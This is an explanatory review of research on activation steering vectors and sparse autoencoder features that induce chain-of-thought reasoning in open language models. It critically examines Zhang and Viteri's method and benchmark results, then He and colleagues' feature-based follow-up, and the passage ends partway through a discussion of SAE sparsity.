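# Steering vectors that induce chain-of-thought reasoning without a prompt

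## How Zhang and Viteri built and injected the vector

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's activations as it runs, to change its output without changing its weights. In *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Language Models*, Zhang and Viteri (2024) built one to induce step-by-step reasoning. They ran two small open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, once with an instruction to reason in steps and once with an instruction to answer immediately. They then averaged the activations in each case and subtracted one average from the other. With the resulting vector added and no such instruction in the input, the models scored about as well on reasoning benchmarks as they did when instructed to reason in steps. Later researchers have repeated the method on other models, tried sparser and trained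 vectors, and disagreed about whether such a vector triggers an ability the model already has or adds one.

### Prompting for a chain of thought

A chain of thought (CoT) is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. Writing them helps because a model produces text one piece at a time and takes everything written so far as input, so it can use a subtotal from the third line in the fourth. A CoT prompt is an instruction that asks for these steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique by putting sample questions with step-by-step solutions ahead of the real question. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could work without examples. It raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI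 model of the time, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, but lowered it from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. CoT has since become a standard way of prompting, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

The sentence contains no information about the problem. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, took this as a sign that models have abilities that an ordinary question doesn't bring out, and suggested that changing a model's internal state might bring them out more reliably than changing its input.

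### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each layer takes the current vector for a token, computes something from it and adds the result back, producing a running sum called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the value of that sum for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 XL, an older model that Turner and colleagues used, each activation consists of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token.

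The residual stream does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, where whatever a layer adds persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. This makes steering possible, because a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 16 reaches layer 17 in the same way as the outputs of the model's own layers, and every later layer can use it. The effect also spreads to later tokens, because the attention part of each layer copies information from one token's stream into the streams of later tokens. If the change makes an opening such as "First" more probable than a bare number, the reply starts differently, and the model continues from that opening.

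Turner and colleagues called their version of this activation addition. They subtracted a model's activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to its activations while it continued other text. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love, while the unsteered model produced an insult. A vector made from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, so subtracting their activations cancelled nearly everything else.

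### The recipe

Zhang and Viteri kept the averaging over many questions but contrasted whole instructions. They wrote two system prompts, which are instructions a chat model receives before the user's message. The CoT version was "You are a helpful AI Assistant who answers questions step by step". The direct-answer version was "You are an AI Assistant who answers questions immediately without elaboration". Both models received the same two prompts, and the user's message contained only the benchmark question.

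The questions came from three benchmarks, in the hope that a broad mixture would keep the vector from fitting one topic, one type of question or one level of difficulty. The revised paper lists 297 of them:

- 100 from the training portion of GSM8K
- 72 from BIG-bench Lite, three for each of its 24 language tasks
- about 125 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that runs from school mathematics to law (Zhang and Viteri describe these as two per subject, though two for each of 57 subjects would make 114)

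The construction uses no correct answers and no training. It needs only the activations from one layer while the model processes each question under each instruction. For question i under instruction k, write a(i, k, t) for the activation at token position t in that layer, and T for the number of token positions, which varies with the question and the instruction. The first average runs over token positions:

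m(i, k) = (1/T) · Σₜ a(i, k, t)

This leaves one vector per question and instruction. The second average runs over the N questions in the corpus, and the steering vector v is the difference between the two results:

v = (1/N) · Σᵢ m(i, CoT) − (1/N) · Σᵢ m(i, direct)

A long question therefore counts for no more than a short one. To steer, one takes an activation h at the same layer and replaces it with

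h′ = h + c · v

where c is the coefficient, a single number that sets the strength of the push.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the corpus has only two questions. Under the CoT prompt, the mean activations over token positions are (2, 1) for the first question and (4, 1) for the second, which average to (3, 1). Under the direct-answer prompt, they are (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). The steering vector is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). With a coefficient of 0.5, steering adds (1, −0.5), so an activation of (5, 5) becomes (6, 4.5).

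Because each question appears under both instructions, the subtraction can also come before the averaging. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, note that the two orders give identical results for paired prompts. In the example, the differences are (1, 0) for the first question and (3, −2) for the second, and their average is again (2, −1), which matches neither question's own difference. The vector is an average over the corpus, and the model receives the same one whatever the question.

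### What the average contains

Subtraction removes what the two conditions share, which is mainly the content of the questions. The resulting vector keeps everything that differs between them, including differences other than reasoning.

The two system prompts differ in wording. An average over all token positions includes the instruction's tokens, so "step by step" goes into one mean and "immediately without elaboration" into the other. The activations at the question's tokens also carry traces of the instruction, because attention passes information forward from earlier tokens. The word "helpful" also occurs in only one of the prompts. Panickssery and colleagues had much less of this problem because their pairs differed in one letter and they took the activation at that letter.

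The two instructions also call for different replies, one long and often in numbered steps, the other a few words. If part of an activation tracks the reply's length or layout, the subtraction preserves that part just as well as it would preserve a part specific to reasoning. The coefficient then scales everything that remains, so it can't strengthen the reasoning part alone. If a steered model writes more and scores better, that result doesn't show which part was responsible.

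Zhang and Viteri list among their limitations that they did not rigorously isolate CoT reasoning and that the vector may contain noise from other concepts. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to averaged difference vectors in general in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They argue that such vectors mix the reasoning signal with formatting, verbosity and incidental features of the prompt.

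He and his colleagues also question averaging over positions. They suspect that the signal for step-by-step reasoning is strongest at the start of a reply, in which case later tokens would dilute it. Their evidence comes from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, the directions into which a separately trained network decomposes activations. Activations from the first generation step worked better for finding reasoning-related features than averages over the whole generated text. This result does not carry over directly to Zhang and Viteri's vector, which was built differently, but it suggests that averaging over every position is a crude way to look for the signal. Averaging does help reduce the effect of individual tokens' peculiarities, and Zhang and Viteri cite earlier work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which it gave a more accurate probe for truthfulness.

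### Single and continuous injection

For the steered runs, Zhang and Viteri gave the models the plain question with no system prompt. They added the scaled vector to the residual stream using a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the model computes the chosen layer. They tried two schedules for adding it.

In single injection, they added the vector once, with a large coefficient, at the end of the user's input. (For Llama, their appendix specifies both the beginning and the end of the input.) The vector affects the tokens the model then generates only through their attention to the altered position. That position competes for attention with all the others in the input, so a small coefficient could easily have too little effect.

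In continuous injection, they added the vector at each newly generated token, so a reply of 100 tokens involves 100 additions. Belitsky and colleagues describe how the effects compound. A change at one layer affects all the layers above it and also later tokens, where the next addition acts on activations that the earlier ones have already shifted. Small changes can thus accumulate into what they call "oversteering", which makes the text worse. Belitsky and colleagues have an interest in this argument, since they propose an alternative that edits the model's stored record of the input once, before generation starts. But Panickssery and colleagues, who also added their vector at every token after the prompt, had already found that larger coefficients made open-ended text worse, as judged by both human readers and GPT-4. Continuous injection therefore needs a much smaller coefficient.

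Zhang and Viteri chose the layer and coefficient by trying combinations on the first 300 test questions of GSM8K and keeping the best. Those questions are also part of the test set on which they reported their GSM8K scores. They settled on layer 16 and a coefficient of 20 for single injection in Llama, and on layer 13 and a coefficient of 1 for continuous injection in Mistral. They also ran continuous injection in Llama and single injection in Mistral, but the only detail they give about those settings is that single injection in Mistral used a larger coefficient.

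Both layers are at or slightly below the middle of the stack, roughly in line with Turner and colleagues' finding that the middle layers were most effective. The coefficients multiply different vectors, which may differ in size, so each addition in Llama was not necessarily twenty times as strong as one in Mistral. Zhang and Viteri judged that Llama did better with single injection and Mistral with continuous injection. They do not explain the difference and leave it to further work.

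### The two versions of the paper

Zhang and Viteri first released the paper in September 2024 and revised it by March 2025. They presented it at a workshop on neural network weights as data at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. They describe a corpus of 397 questions in the first version and about 300 in the later one. They also report one injection method per model in the first version and two in the later one.

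The change of corpus matters for replication because a different set of questions would normally produce a different vector. The models also ran at temperature 1, so they picked each token partly at random, and each published score comes from a single run. Even the same vector, added at the same layer with the same coefficient, would therefore probably not reproduce the scores exactly.

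## What the benchmark scores show

Zhang and Viteri compared the steered models with the same models under a CoT prompt, which asked them in the user's message to answer "thinking step by step". They used four benchmarks:

- **GSM8K:** the grade-school maths word problems, each with a number as the answer
- **MMLU:** the multiple-choice test of many subjects, from which they drew 1,000 questions at random
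- **ARC-Challenge:** the harder part of a set of multiple-choice school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI
- **SAT Math:** the maths section of the American college entrance exam, taken from AGIEval, a collection of admission and qualification exams

The paper's main text gives the wrong name and citation for the third benchmark. It calls the benchmark the "ARC-AGI Reasoning Challenge" and cites François Chollet's 2019 paper, which introduced an unrelated set of visual puzzles with the same initials. The scores are for the Allen Institute's questions, which the appendix describes.

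### The scores

All figures are percentages of correct answers, and the average gives each benchmark equal weight.

| Model and condition | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | SAT Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CoT prompt | 73.90 | 65.60 | 80.46 | 59.09 | 69.76 |
| Llama, single injection | 79.15 | 64.20 | 81.23 | 61.40 | 71.50 |
| Llama, continuous injection | 78.32 | 64.50 | 80.46 | 62.72 | 71.50 |
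| Mistral, CoT prompt | 50.72 | 48.95 | 60.75 | 40.00 | 50.11 |
| Mistral, single injection | 51.40 | 48.20 | 66.64 | 38.70 | 51.24 |
| Mistral, continuous injection | 48.20 | 52.30 | 62.70 | 42.30 | 51.38 |

The paper's main table reports single injection for Llama and continuous injection for Mistral. With these methods, steering beats the CoT prompt on three of the four benchmarks for each model, losing only on MMLU for Llama and on GSM8K for Mistral. With the other method for each model, reported in an appendix, steering beats the prompt on two benchmarks and ties on ARC-Challenge for Llama, and beats it on two for Mistral. If the better method were used for each benchmark, steering would beat the prompt on all four for Mistral.

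Such a count would favor steering, because steering gets two attempts at each benchmark and the CoT prompt gets only one. If all three conditions were equally good, the CoT prompt would have the highest score only a third of the time. Steering would then win about five of the eight comparisons by chance, and it would win seven or more, as it does under this count, about one time in five.

### Sampling error

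A benchmark is a sample of the questions one could ask, and at temperature 1 each reply is partly random too. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors about one time in twenty.

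The appendix lists 1,000 test questions for GSM8K, but the test set has 1,319, as *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026), a later paper on steering, reports. The scores fit the larger number. With 1,000 questions, every score would be a multiple of 0.1, so 79.15 would be impossible, but 1,044 correct answers out of 1,319 is 79.15%. The appendix gives only rough sizes for ARC-Challenge and SAT Math. The scores fit 1,172 questions for ARC-Challenge (943 correct is 80.46%) and 220 for SAT Math (130 correct is 59.09%). Some scores fit only if Zhang and Viteri rounded them to one decimal. Two of Mistral's scores do not fit at all. Its 48.95 on MMLU is impossible with 1,000 questions, and its 38.70 on SAT Math is slightly off the nearest possible value, 38.64. Both discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison.

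On GSM8K, Llama's two scores have standard errors of 1.21 and 1.12 points, so the standard error of their difference is 1.65 points. The gain of 5.25 points from single injection is therefore 3.2 standard errors. SAT Math has a sixth as many questions, so the standard error of the difference rises to 4.65 points, and the larger of Llama's gains on that benchmark, 3.63 points, is only 0.8 standard errors. The following table shows the steered score minus the CoT-prompted score for every comparison, with the size of the difference in standard errors in brackets.

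| | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | SAT Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single | +5.25 (3.2) | −1.40 (0.7) | +0.77 (0.5) | +2.31 (0.5) |
| Llama, continuous | +4.42 (2.7) | −1.10 (0.5) | 0.00 (0.0) | +3.63 (0.8) |
| Mistral, single | +0.68 (0.3) | −0.75 (0.3) | +5.89 (3.0) | −1.30 (0.3) |
| Mistral, continuous | −2.52 (1.3) | +3.35 (1.5) | +1.95 (1.0) | +2.30 (0.5) |

Only three of the sixteen differences exceed two standard errors: both of Llama's on GSM8K, and Mistral's on ARC-Challenge with single injection. The other thirteen could easily be due to chance. The average score is higher with steering by 1.7 points for Llama and by 1.1 to 1.3 points for Mistral, or about one standard error.

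This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both come from the same questions. A paired test is usually more sensitive. One such test is McNemar's, which uses only the questions that the model answered correctly in one condition and incorrectly in the other. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses it for some comparisons. The test requires results for each question, but Zhang and Viteri give only totals.

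Llama's gain on GSM8K is also somewhat inflated, because the layer and coefficient were chosen using 300 of the 1,319 test questions. Picking the best of many settings favours those that scored well on the 300 by chance. A score on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the winner of a large search might look 5 to 7 points better on them than it really is. That would add between 1 and 1.6 points to the score on the whole test set, so most of the 5.25-point gain would remain.

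The CoT prompt had no such advantage, since Zhang and Viteri report only one wording and no search for a better one. Changing the prompt can shift scores by as much as the gain itself. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the worked examples and instructions given to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly later model, and its GSM8K scores ranged from 72.8% to 84.4%. Llama's result therefore shows that a tuned vector beat one particular CoT prompt, not that steering beats prompting in general.

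### The missing baseline

A larger gap in the evidence is that the table has no score for either model answering the plain question without steering. Steering might have raised a low score to the level of the CoT prompt, or left a score that was already there roughly where it was. The usual way to tell these apart is the share of the gap recovered:

share = (S − U) / (C − U)

Here S is the steered accuracy, U the unsteered accuracy and C the accuracy with a CoT prompt. A share of 0 means that steering did not change accuracy, and a share of 1 means that it raised accuracy as much as the prompt did. The share is negative if steering lowered accuracy.

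Computing the share of the gap that the vector recovered requires U, the score with neither the vector nor the CoT prompt, and the published scores barely constrain that share. With continuous injection, Mistral scored 48.20 on GSM8K, against 50.72 with the CoT prompt. If U were 20, the vector would have recovered 92% of the gap. If U were 47, the share would be 32%, and if U were 49, the vector would have made the model worse. When U is close to C, the score with the CoT prompt, the denominator C − U is so small that sampling error makes the result unreliable.

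The paper's examples suggest that U may not have been low. In one GSM8K problem, four schools each send a girls' team and a boys' team to a basketball tournament, with five players and a coach per team. The unsteered model calculates that each team has six people, then multiplies six by four schools and answers 24. The steered model calculates the same team sizes, but adds the two teams together before multiplying and gets the correct answer, 48. In another problem, a trader buys bags of wheat at $20, pays $2 to transport each one, sells them at $30 and makes a total profit of $400. The unsteered Llama model subtracts 20 from 30, divides 400 by 10 and answers 40 bags. The steered model includes the transport cost, sets up 30x = 22x + 400 and gets 50.

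Both unsteered replies are chains of thought, so the model did not need a vector to start reasoning in steps. Each reply does contain a mistake (one omits a team, the other a cost). *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Viteri, 2024), the first version of the paper, states that the steered and unsteered models both received only the benchmark question, so no instruction prompted those steps. (That version attributes the unsteered basketball reply to Llama and the steered one to Mistral. The revised version attributes both to Mistral, which is more plausible because their wording is so similar.) The steered replies are more careful, but two selected examples at temperature 1 are weak evidence that steering makes replies more careful, because the unsteered model might have got either problem right on a second try.

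### Step-by-step answers without a prompt

Instruction-tuned models often reason in steps unasked, because their training data contain so many worked solutions. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, note that Llama 3.1 does so by default on reasoning problems. How much a CoT prompt then adds depends on the model. Pushkin and colleagues measured it on GSM8K by comparing the plain question with the same question plus "Let's think step by step":

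| Model | Plain question | CoT prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 2.3 |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 2.3 |

Mathstral, Mistral AI's model for mathematics, and Qwen2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had little gap for a steering vector to close. Llama 3.1 had a larger one, and one of Pushkin and colleagues' examples suggests why. When asked how much water was in a mixture of two fruit drinks, the model gave a wrong answer, 16 litres, before working through the problem. It reached the correct figure of 15 along the way but then returned to 16. A CoT prompt or a steering vector could help such a model by making it reason before it answers.

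Llama 3 is closely related to Llama 3.1. If its gap was also about 14 points, its unsteered score in Zhang and Viteri's set-up would have been near 60, and single injection would have added about 19 points. That would be a substantial effect, but it is a guess based on a different model and a different CoT prompt. Mistral has no comparably close relative on which to base a guess, since Mathstral had extra training in mathematics.

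Prompting for step-by-step reasoning doesn't improve accuracy in some models. Yeom and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a reply in no fixed order. With unrestricted generation, accuracy on GSM8K was 76.9% when the instruction set the answer's format and left room for reasoning without asking for it. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy to 74.3%.

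Newer models can keep reasoning even when their built-in thinking mode is switched off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that with this mode off, 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's replies to open-ended questions still contained explicit reasoning. Across the models they tested, such reasoning was most common on open-ended questions, less common on multiple-choice questions and rarest on yes-or-no questions. Of Zhang and Viteri's four benchmarks, only GSM8K is open-ended, so their unsteered models may have reasoned less on the other three.

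CoT may hardly matter on two of those three benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found little or no difference on ARC-Challenge between a CoT prompt and a direct-answer prompt. On MMLU, the two prompts scored almost the same except where the question or the reply contained an equals sign, and such cases accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. A vector that did nothing could therefore match a CoT prompt on either benchmark. CoT helps with maths in general and raised GSM8K scores by up to 66.9 points, so GSM8K and SAT Math are the informative benchmarks in the table, although SAT Math has too few questions to separate the conditions.

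The size of the gap also depends on which unsteered condition is the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3% on GSM8K when given the plain question. Dutta and colleagues got 66.8% with a mild direct-answer prompt ("Give me the answer directly"), but the model still wrote 93 tokens on average. He and colleagues got 24.5% with a direct-answer prompt that cut replies to 17 tokens. The same steered score of 75% would close 55% of the gap by Pushkin and colleagues' figures and 92% by He and colleagues'. The share of the gap closed is therefore a poor measure of what a vector adds to ordinary use when the baseline is a direct-answer prompt.

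### Other missing controls

Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs its output, so a steering experiment should include a random vector of the same size. Zhang and Viteri report no such test, so it is unclear whether the direction of their vector matters or only its size. Dutta and colleagues used one for a different method, which steers a few attention heads towards the activations that precede correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, their vectors raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%, while random vectors of equal size in the same heads lowered it to 39.7%. Reversing their vectors lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 65.0% without steering to 46.8%. These results show that the direction of their vectors matters as well as the size.

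Choosing the layer and coefficient on questions outside the test set would have removed the inflation in the GSM8K score. Dutta and colleagues compared candidate layers on 300 questions outside their training and test sets, and He and colleagues also used a separate validation split.

Zhang and Viteri do not report output lengths, so it is unclear whether Llama's lead on GSM8K came with longer replies. Dutta and colleagues report lengths throughout, and their steered models came close to CoT accuracy with 20 to 70% fewer tokens.

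Length is still only an indirect sign of reasoning, since a decisive step can fit in a short reply and padding can lengthen a reply without adding any reasoning. Lei and colleagues measured reasoning more directly by having another model judge whether the text before the answer contained an inference. Its judgments matched those of human annotators 98.8% of the time. Such a measure could be used on steered and unsteered replies to test Zhang and Viteri's claim that the vector consistently steers models towards CoT, which they support only with example replies and accuracy scores.

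The scores also depend on the method used to extract the final answer from a reply. Pushkin and colleagues scored one set of Llama 3.1 replies at 10.6% when a fixed rule searched for the answer in the expected format, and at 78.0% when they prompted the model to state it. Zhang and Viteri avoided most of this problem by having GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, extract the answers. But on GSM8K it received the question as well as the reply. They told it not to solve the question itself, but do not report how often it did so anyway.

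### Generalisation to new questions

Zhang and Viteri included SAT Math to test the steered models on unfamiliar questions, and none of its questions were used to derive the vector. Llama gained only five questions out of 220 with single injection and eight with continuous injection. Mistral lost about three with single injection and gained five with continuous injection. All four differences are well under one standard error. SAT Math is also fairly close to the questions used to derive the vector, a third of which were maths problems from GSM8K.

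ARC-Challenge is also absent from the list of source questions, and it offers better evidence. Mistral's gain of 5.89 points with single injection is three standard errors, and the probability of at least one difference that large arising by chance among sixteen is at most about 5%. The gain is puzzling, though, because step-by-step reasoning usually makes little difference on this benchmark. The CoT prompt may have lowered Mistral's score below its level on the plain question, in which case the vector only avoided that drop. The gain also shrinks to 1.95 points with continuous injection, the method Zhang and Viteri prefer for Mistral.

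Dutta and colleagues' transfer test includes unsteered scores, so readers can see how much steering improved each result. They took vectors fitted on GSM8K and on MATH problems and applied them unchanged to two other benchmarks. On GSM-Plus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B from 60.4% to 71.1% and Qwen3 4B from 65.6% to 80.4%. On HARP, a harder set of competition problems, Qwen3 rose from 35.4% to 49.1%, but Llama rose only from 21.5% to 22.7%.

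## Steering models that were told to answer directly

He et al. measured each model's accuracy without steering, which Zhang and Viteri left out, and used it as a baseline to compare an averaged difference vector with sparse autoencoder features. They worked with six models: Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, Qwen3 0.6B and 4B, and Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They tested the averaged vector on three of them.

The unsteered models received a direct-answer prompt, "Give me the answer directly without explanations", rather than the plain question. The Qwen version also forbids reasoning, asks for a single sentence and includes a tag that switches off the model's thinking mode. A vector that works under a direct-answer prompt therefore has to override an instruction. When Yeom and colleagues checked replies to 250 GSM8K questions, they found reasoning in none of them under a direct-answer prompt and in 96.4%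 when the prompt only set the format of the answer. The median reply was 4 tokens long with the direct-answer prompt and 277 with the format prompt. They tested diffusion models, but direct-answer prompts probably suppress reasoning in other models too.

Zhang and Viteri averaged activations over all token positions, while He and colleagues used only the activation at the last token of the prompt. He and colleagues averaged this activation over GSM8K training questions under each prompt, then subtracted one average from the other. In Llama's chat format, the last token is part of the marker that opens the model's reply. It is the same under both prompts, so the wording of the instructions can affect the vector only through attention. He and colleagues also injected the vector differently, adding it once, at the first generated token.

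### Results for the averaged vector

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of tokens per reply in brackets.

| Model | Direct-answer prompt | With averaged vector | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 68.4% (88) | about 80% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% (32) | 34.6% (32) | about 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 16.2% (46) | about 11% |

Llama scored 79.3% with a CoT prompt, close to the 81.4% that Pushkin and colleagues measured for the same model. Adding the vector at one token restored most of the accuracy that the direct-answer prompt had removed, and made replies five times as long. Accuracy rose by 43.9 points, about 25 standard errors. This is much better evidence that an averaged vector can make a model reason in steps than Zhang and Viteri's scores are.

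Steering failed on Qwen, changing neither accuracy nor reply length. On Gemma, the average length rose to 46 tokens with a standard deviation of 118, so a few replies became long while most stayed short. Gemma's baseline is also suspect. The direct-answer template in the paper's appendix ends with the marker that normally ends a text, and the CoT template does not. If He and colleagues ran the template as printed, Gemma had to start its reply after an end-of-text marker, which might explain its baseline score of only 8.4%.

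The vector did little on a second benchmark, a BIG-Bench Hard task in which the model works out the order of three objects from a few clues. Llama rose from 50.8% to 56.0% and Qwen from 83.2% to 83.6%, while Gemma stayed at 59.6%. The scores are consistent with a test of 250 questions, in which case Llama's gain would be only 1.2 standard errors. Replies stayed at 3, 13 and 5 tokens on average, so the vector did not induce written reasoning. He and colleagues had built it from GSM8K questions alone. Zhang and Viteri mixed their sources to avoid this narrowness, so their vector might have transferred better.

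### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list z:

z = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from that list:

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets negative values to zero, and the W and b terms are learned. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping most entries of z at zero, either by penalising their total size or by retaining only the k largest. For the Qwen models, He and colleagues trained their own SAEs with k = 192. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the model's activations. (The appendix gives the SAE for Qwen3 4B 26,624 features, but three of the five that He and colleagues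 steered have higher numbers, so one of the two must be wrong.)

Boosting a feature means adding a multiple of its direction to the activation. Unlike the averaged vector, that direction represents a single component of the activation, isolated by the SAE.

He et al. ran 1,000 GSM8K training questions under both prompts and looked for the features whose activations at the first generation step best separated the two. They then boosted the top feature in each Llama model, the top five in each Qwen model and the top ten in each Gemma model, only at the first generated token. In Llama 3.1 8B, they boosted feature 8629 at layer 19 with a strength of 15.

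| Model | GSM8K | Share of the gap recovered | Logic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% (83) | 89% | 61.6% (53) |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.0% (141) | 96% | 88.4% (74) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.0% (243) | about 90% | 65.6% (191) |

Steering Llama with randomly chosen features from the same layer gave an average accuracy of 26.1% on GSM8K over ten runs, barely higher than without steering. The choice of direction therefore matters, at least for this feature. On the logic task, only Llama's gain, 10.8 points, exceeded two standard errors, but all three models wrote out some reasoning when steered.

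He and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that the averaged vector mainly captures how activations differ between the two prompts on one dataset, while the SAE isolates a cleaner signal for reasoning. They may be right, but the comparison slightly favored the SAE features. They injected the averaged vector at the layer they had chosen for those features, and used a coefficient of 10 in all three models. They tuned the coefficient on validation questions, but arriving at the same value in three unrelated models suggests a coarse search, especially since the best strength for the SAE features was 15 in two of these models and 70 in Qwen. The averaged vector might have worked on Qwen with a larger coefficient or at another layer. On Llama, where it did work, the SAE feature beat it by only 4.9 points.

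### How the reply begins

He and colleagues argue that the features switch the model into a reasoning mode but do not improve the reasoning itself. In an example from GSM8K, Llama's most probable first tokens under the direct-answer prompt were a dollar sign and numbers such as 16 and 12. After they boosted feature 8629, the most probable first token was "Let", as in "Let's".

The timing results fit this account. Boosting the single feature at the second step or later had little effect, and accuracy soon fell back towards the unsteered level. Accuracy declined more gradually with the top ten features. By the second step, an unsteered model has often already written part of its answer, and some direct replies are only about three tokens long, so steering that late can change almost nothing.

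Boosting the feature under a CoT prompt added little, as one would expect if the prompt had already activated it. But the feature's activity without boosting fits this explanation less well. He and colleagues recorded its highest activation in the first 20 tokens of Llama's replies to 200 GSM8K questions. The average was 0.10 under the CoT prompt and 0.01 under the direct-answer prompt. The correlation with prompt type was 0.14, which accounts for only 2% of the variance, though they call the association strong. The standard deviation under the CoT prompt was 0.41, four times the average. If the feature had the same strength whenever it was active, it would have been active in only about 6% of those replies. Llama does reason under a CoT prompt, so although boosting feature 8629 can start a chain of thought, the prompt must usually start one without much help from that feature.

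Activation had no detectable correlation with whether the answer was correct (−0.02 under the CoT prompt and −0.06 under the direct-answer prompt). This is compatible with activation acting as a switch that starts reasoning, since a model can reason and still answer incorrectly.

To check whether the feature simply tracks the look of a worked solution, He and colleagues wrote an imitation CoT prompt. It told the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore", do no calculations, and then give the answer. The feature was even less active under this prompt than under the direct-answer prompt, whereas prompts such as "Think carefully before answering" activated it at least as much as the CoT prompt. The first result is limited evidence, because the imitation prompt also forbids reasoning and the feature was already close to zero under the direct-answer prompt.

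The features also depend on the questions used to find them. He et al. repeated the search on the logic task and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared the top 25 features from each dataset. By their overlap scores, GSM8K shares about five of its 25 features with GPQA and four with the logic task, while GPQA and the logic task share eleven. Steering with features found on GPQA raised accuracy on GSM8K and the logic task, but neither steering nor a CoT prompt consistently helped on GPQA itself.

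### Suppressing the features

If CoT depends on these features, removing them should harm it. He et al. gave Qwen3 4B a CoT prompt and subtracted the contribution of its top 25 features at layer 29, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote the reply.

| Benchmark | CoT prompt | With features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.1% (421) | 12.1% (479) |
| Logic task | 98.8% (458) | 62.8% (401) |
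| GPQA | 18.8% (510) | 21.7% (476) |

The replies stayed long, but accuracy fell sharply on two of the three benchmarks. He and colleagues conclude that the features contribute to reasoning and not just to length. But removing 25 strong features from every token could damage a model in many ways, and they don't describe a matching test that removes 25 other features.

Suppressing features in another model did cause more general damage. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Weakening or removing the three features with the greatest total activation during thinking disrupted the model's mathematical notation and the box in which it is supposed to put its final answer. Suppressing one of the features also made its text longer and more repetitive. A model that fails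 to state its answer properly scores zero on that question however well it reasoned, which could account for some of Qwen's drop from 61.1% to 12.1%.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the model's activations with and without thinking. With thinking, a few features were very strong, and one of them accounted for 82% to 100% of the 100 strongest token activations, depending on problem difficulty. Without thinking, activity on easy problems was spread over more features. However, they trained a separate SAE for each mode, so the two sets of features don't correspond, and the comparison can't identify a feature that switches thinking on.

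### Features that respond to wording

Features chosen by contrast may detect words that often accompany reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain why SAEs are prone to this. They model an activation during reasoning as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a part that varies with how the reasoning is phrased and organised. The penalty that keeps features sparse shrinks each entry by a fixed amount and sets entries smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the cue has size 3 along one direction, and the varying part has size 0.3 along each of 100 others. The two parts have the same total size (√(100 × 0.3²) = 3). If the penalty removes 0.5 from each entry, the cue shrinks to 2.5 and the varying part becomes zero.

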